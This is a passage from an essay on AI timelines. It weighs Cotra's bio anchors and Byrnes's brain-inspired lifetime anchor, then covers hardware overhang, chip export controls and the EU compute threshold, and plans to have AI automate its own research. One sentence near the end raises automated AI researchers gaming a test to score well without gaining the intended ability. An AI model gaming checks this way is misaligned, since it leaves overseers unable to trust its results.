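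Her overall forecast now looks too late to many people, mainly for another reason. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that she expected training methods to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual gain was about 200%. She had based her figure mostly on one image recognition study and said she had done very little research on the question. A later version of her model gave a median date of 2043, and putting in the newer figures moved it to 2030. According to Alexander, the result would hardly change if the model kept only the estimate based on a brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days, so the comparison with a human lifetime had little influence on the forecast.

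### Byrnes's defence of the lifetime estimate

Byrnes thinks a lifetime's computation could still be a good guide for a different kind of AI. In *Brain inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* (2021), he makes four assumptions: that human intelligence comes from a learning method, that this method is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that someone eventually will. He asks what would follow from these assumptions, but doesn't argue for them there and says he doesn't exactly believe them.

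Cotra's objections are then much weaker. The data needs of today's networks are weak evidence of how much data a different method would need, and no company could have trained a model that way in 2020, because nobody knew how.

Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000. Carlsmith's figure already estimates how much work a computer would have to do to match a brain, so Byrnes thinks a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. He expects a computer to need less computation than the brain does. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might exist only to produce a regular rhythm, and a programmer could replace it with one line of code that calculates a wave.

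The defence depends heavily on the assumptions. Cotra included the penalty partly because engineers might design a worse learning method than evolution did. Byrnes avoids the penalty by assuming that engineers will find the brain's method.

If they do, he thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that training would cost under $10 million and that large, reliable systems would exist within ten years. By then the world would have far more chips than such training needs. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang, and it means a discovery could spread very quickly.

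It is unclear whether copies of a brain-like system could learn different things at the same time and then have everything they learned merged into a single mind. Byrnes imagines ten copies of a child's mind, one reading about trucks, another watching a program about baking, and so on. Animal minds can't split and recombine, so biology provides no evidence either way. If merging is impossible, one system has to go through thirty years of experience in order, and training could take much longer than the amount of computation suggests.

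### Consequences for limits on chips

Governments can restrict powerful AI partly by restricting computation, because large training runs need thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. The United States limits exports of such chips to China. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

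If Byrnes is right, these measures would be much weaker. The training run he predicts would be 1/500 of the European threshold and need only about ten data-center chips. Export controls can keep a country from building a huge data center, but probably not from obtaining ten chips. Governments would have to rely on other measures, such as controlling how people use AI or persuading researchers not to publish a dangerous method. They would also have to prepare before anyone discovered such a method, since there might be little time afterwards.

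Limits on chips would remain useful if better learning requires more computation, as Knoche expects. Most of the data savings described earlier fit this pattern, including the records in the NanoGPT Slowrun. A developer with little data would then need more chips, and the training run would still exceed a threshold measured in FLOP.

Even then, a limit on training would do little to control a finished model, which anyone who has the file can copy. The thresholds would also be harder to apply to a model that keeps learning on the job for years after its release. Regulators would have to decide when its training ends and whether to add up the computation used by copies that share what they learn.

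Someone who thinks important lessons take years of real experience would pay more attention to where AI systems are allowed to work. On that view, hospitals, factories and offices provide the experience that models lack, and a company with a million deployed copies has an advantage that a rival can't match by buying more chips. For Bouchard, who expects a long wait for efficient learning, preparing for a sudden breakthrough is less urgent than dealing with existing systems.

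### Asking AI to solve the problem

Patel says that AI companies plan to handle the jobs they can't prepare models for in advance by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers work out how models can learn from less data. He leaves open whether systems that learn inefficiently can do that research.

The plan assumes that a slow learner can master AI research. It can master much of it, because researchers have published a great many papers and programs, and a computer can often check quickly whether a change helped. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. Leading means doing a task from start to finish under human supervision. AI led or collaborated with people in more than 90% of the work.

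That is a very fast change, but the numbers come from the company, whose own models made the ratings. They also measure the share of work AI does, which could rise a lot through routine programming without AI contributing any important new ideas. Hong and colleagues' result is a useful independent check because their tasks included planning research. The best models still missed about a third of the criteria.

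Automated researchers would also be limited by the weakness they were trying to fix, because early experiments with a truly new way of learning might resemble nothing in their training data. They might make up for this by trying far more ideas than people can. An hour on the Slowrun contest's standard eight-chip machine costs about $20 if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour, so $200,000 would pay for 10,000 one-hour experiments.

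A search like that needs the right measure of success, and the Slowrun's measure, how well a model predicts web text, may be the wrong one. Researchers would need an equally quick test of the ability they want, such as remembering a new skill after a few corrections. They would also have to stop the automated researchers from finding ways to score well on the test without producing that ability.

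Automated researchers would also have to check the best ideas at full scale, since a method that works with 100 million tokens may fail with trillions. If each test took 33 days, as Trinity Large's pretraining did, and depended on the results of the one before, ten tests would take about eleven months, no matter how many researchers there were.
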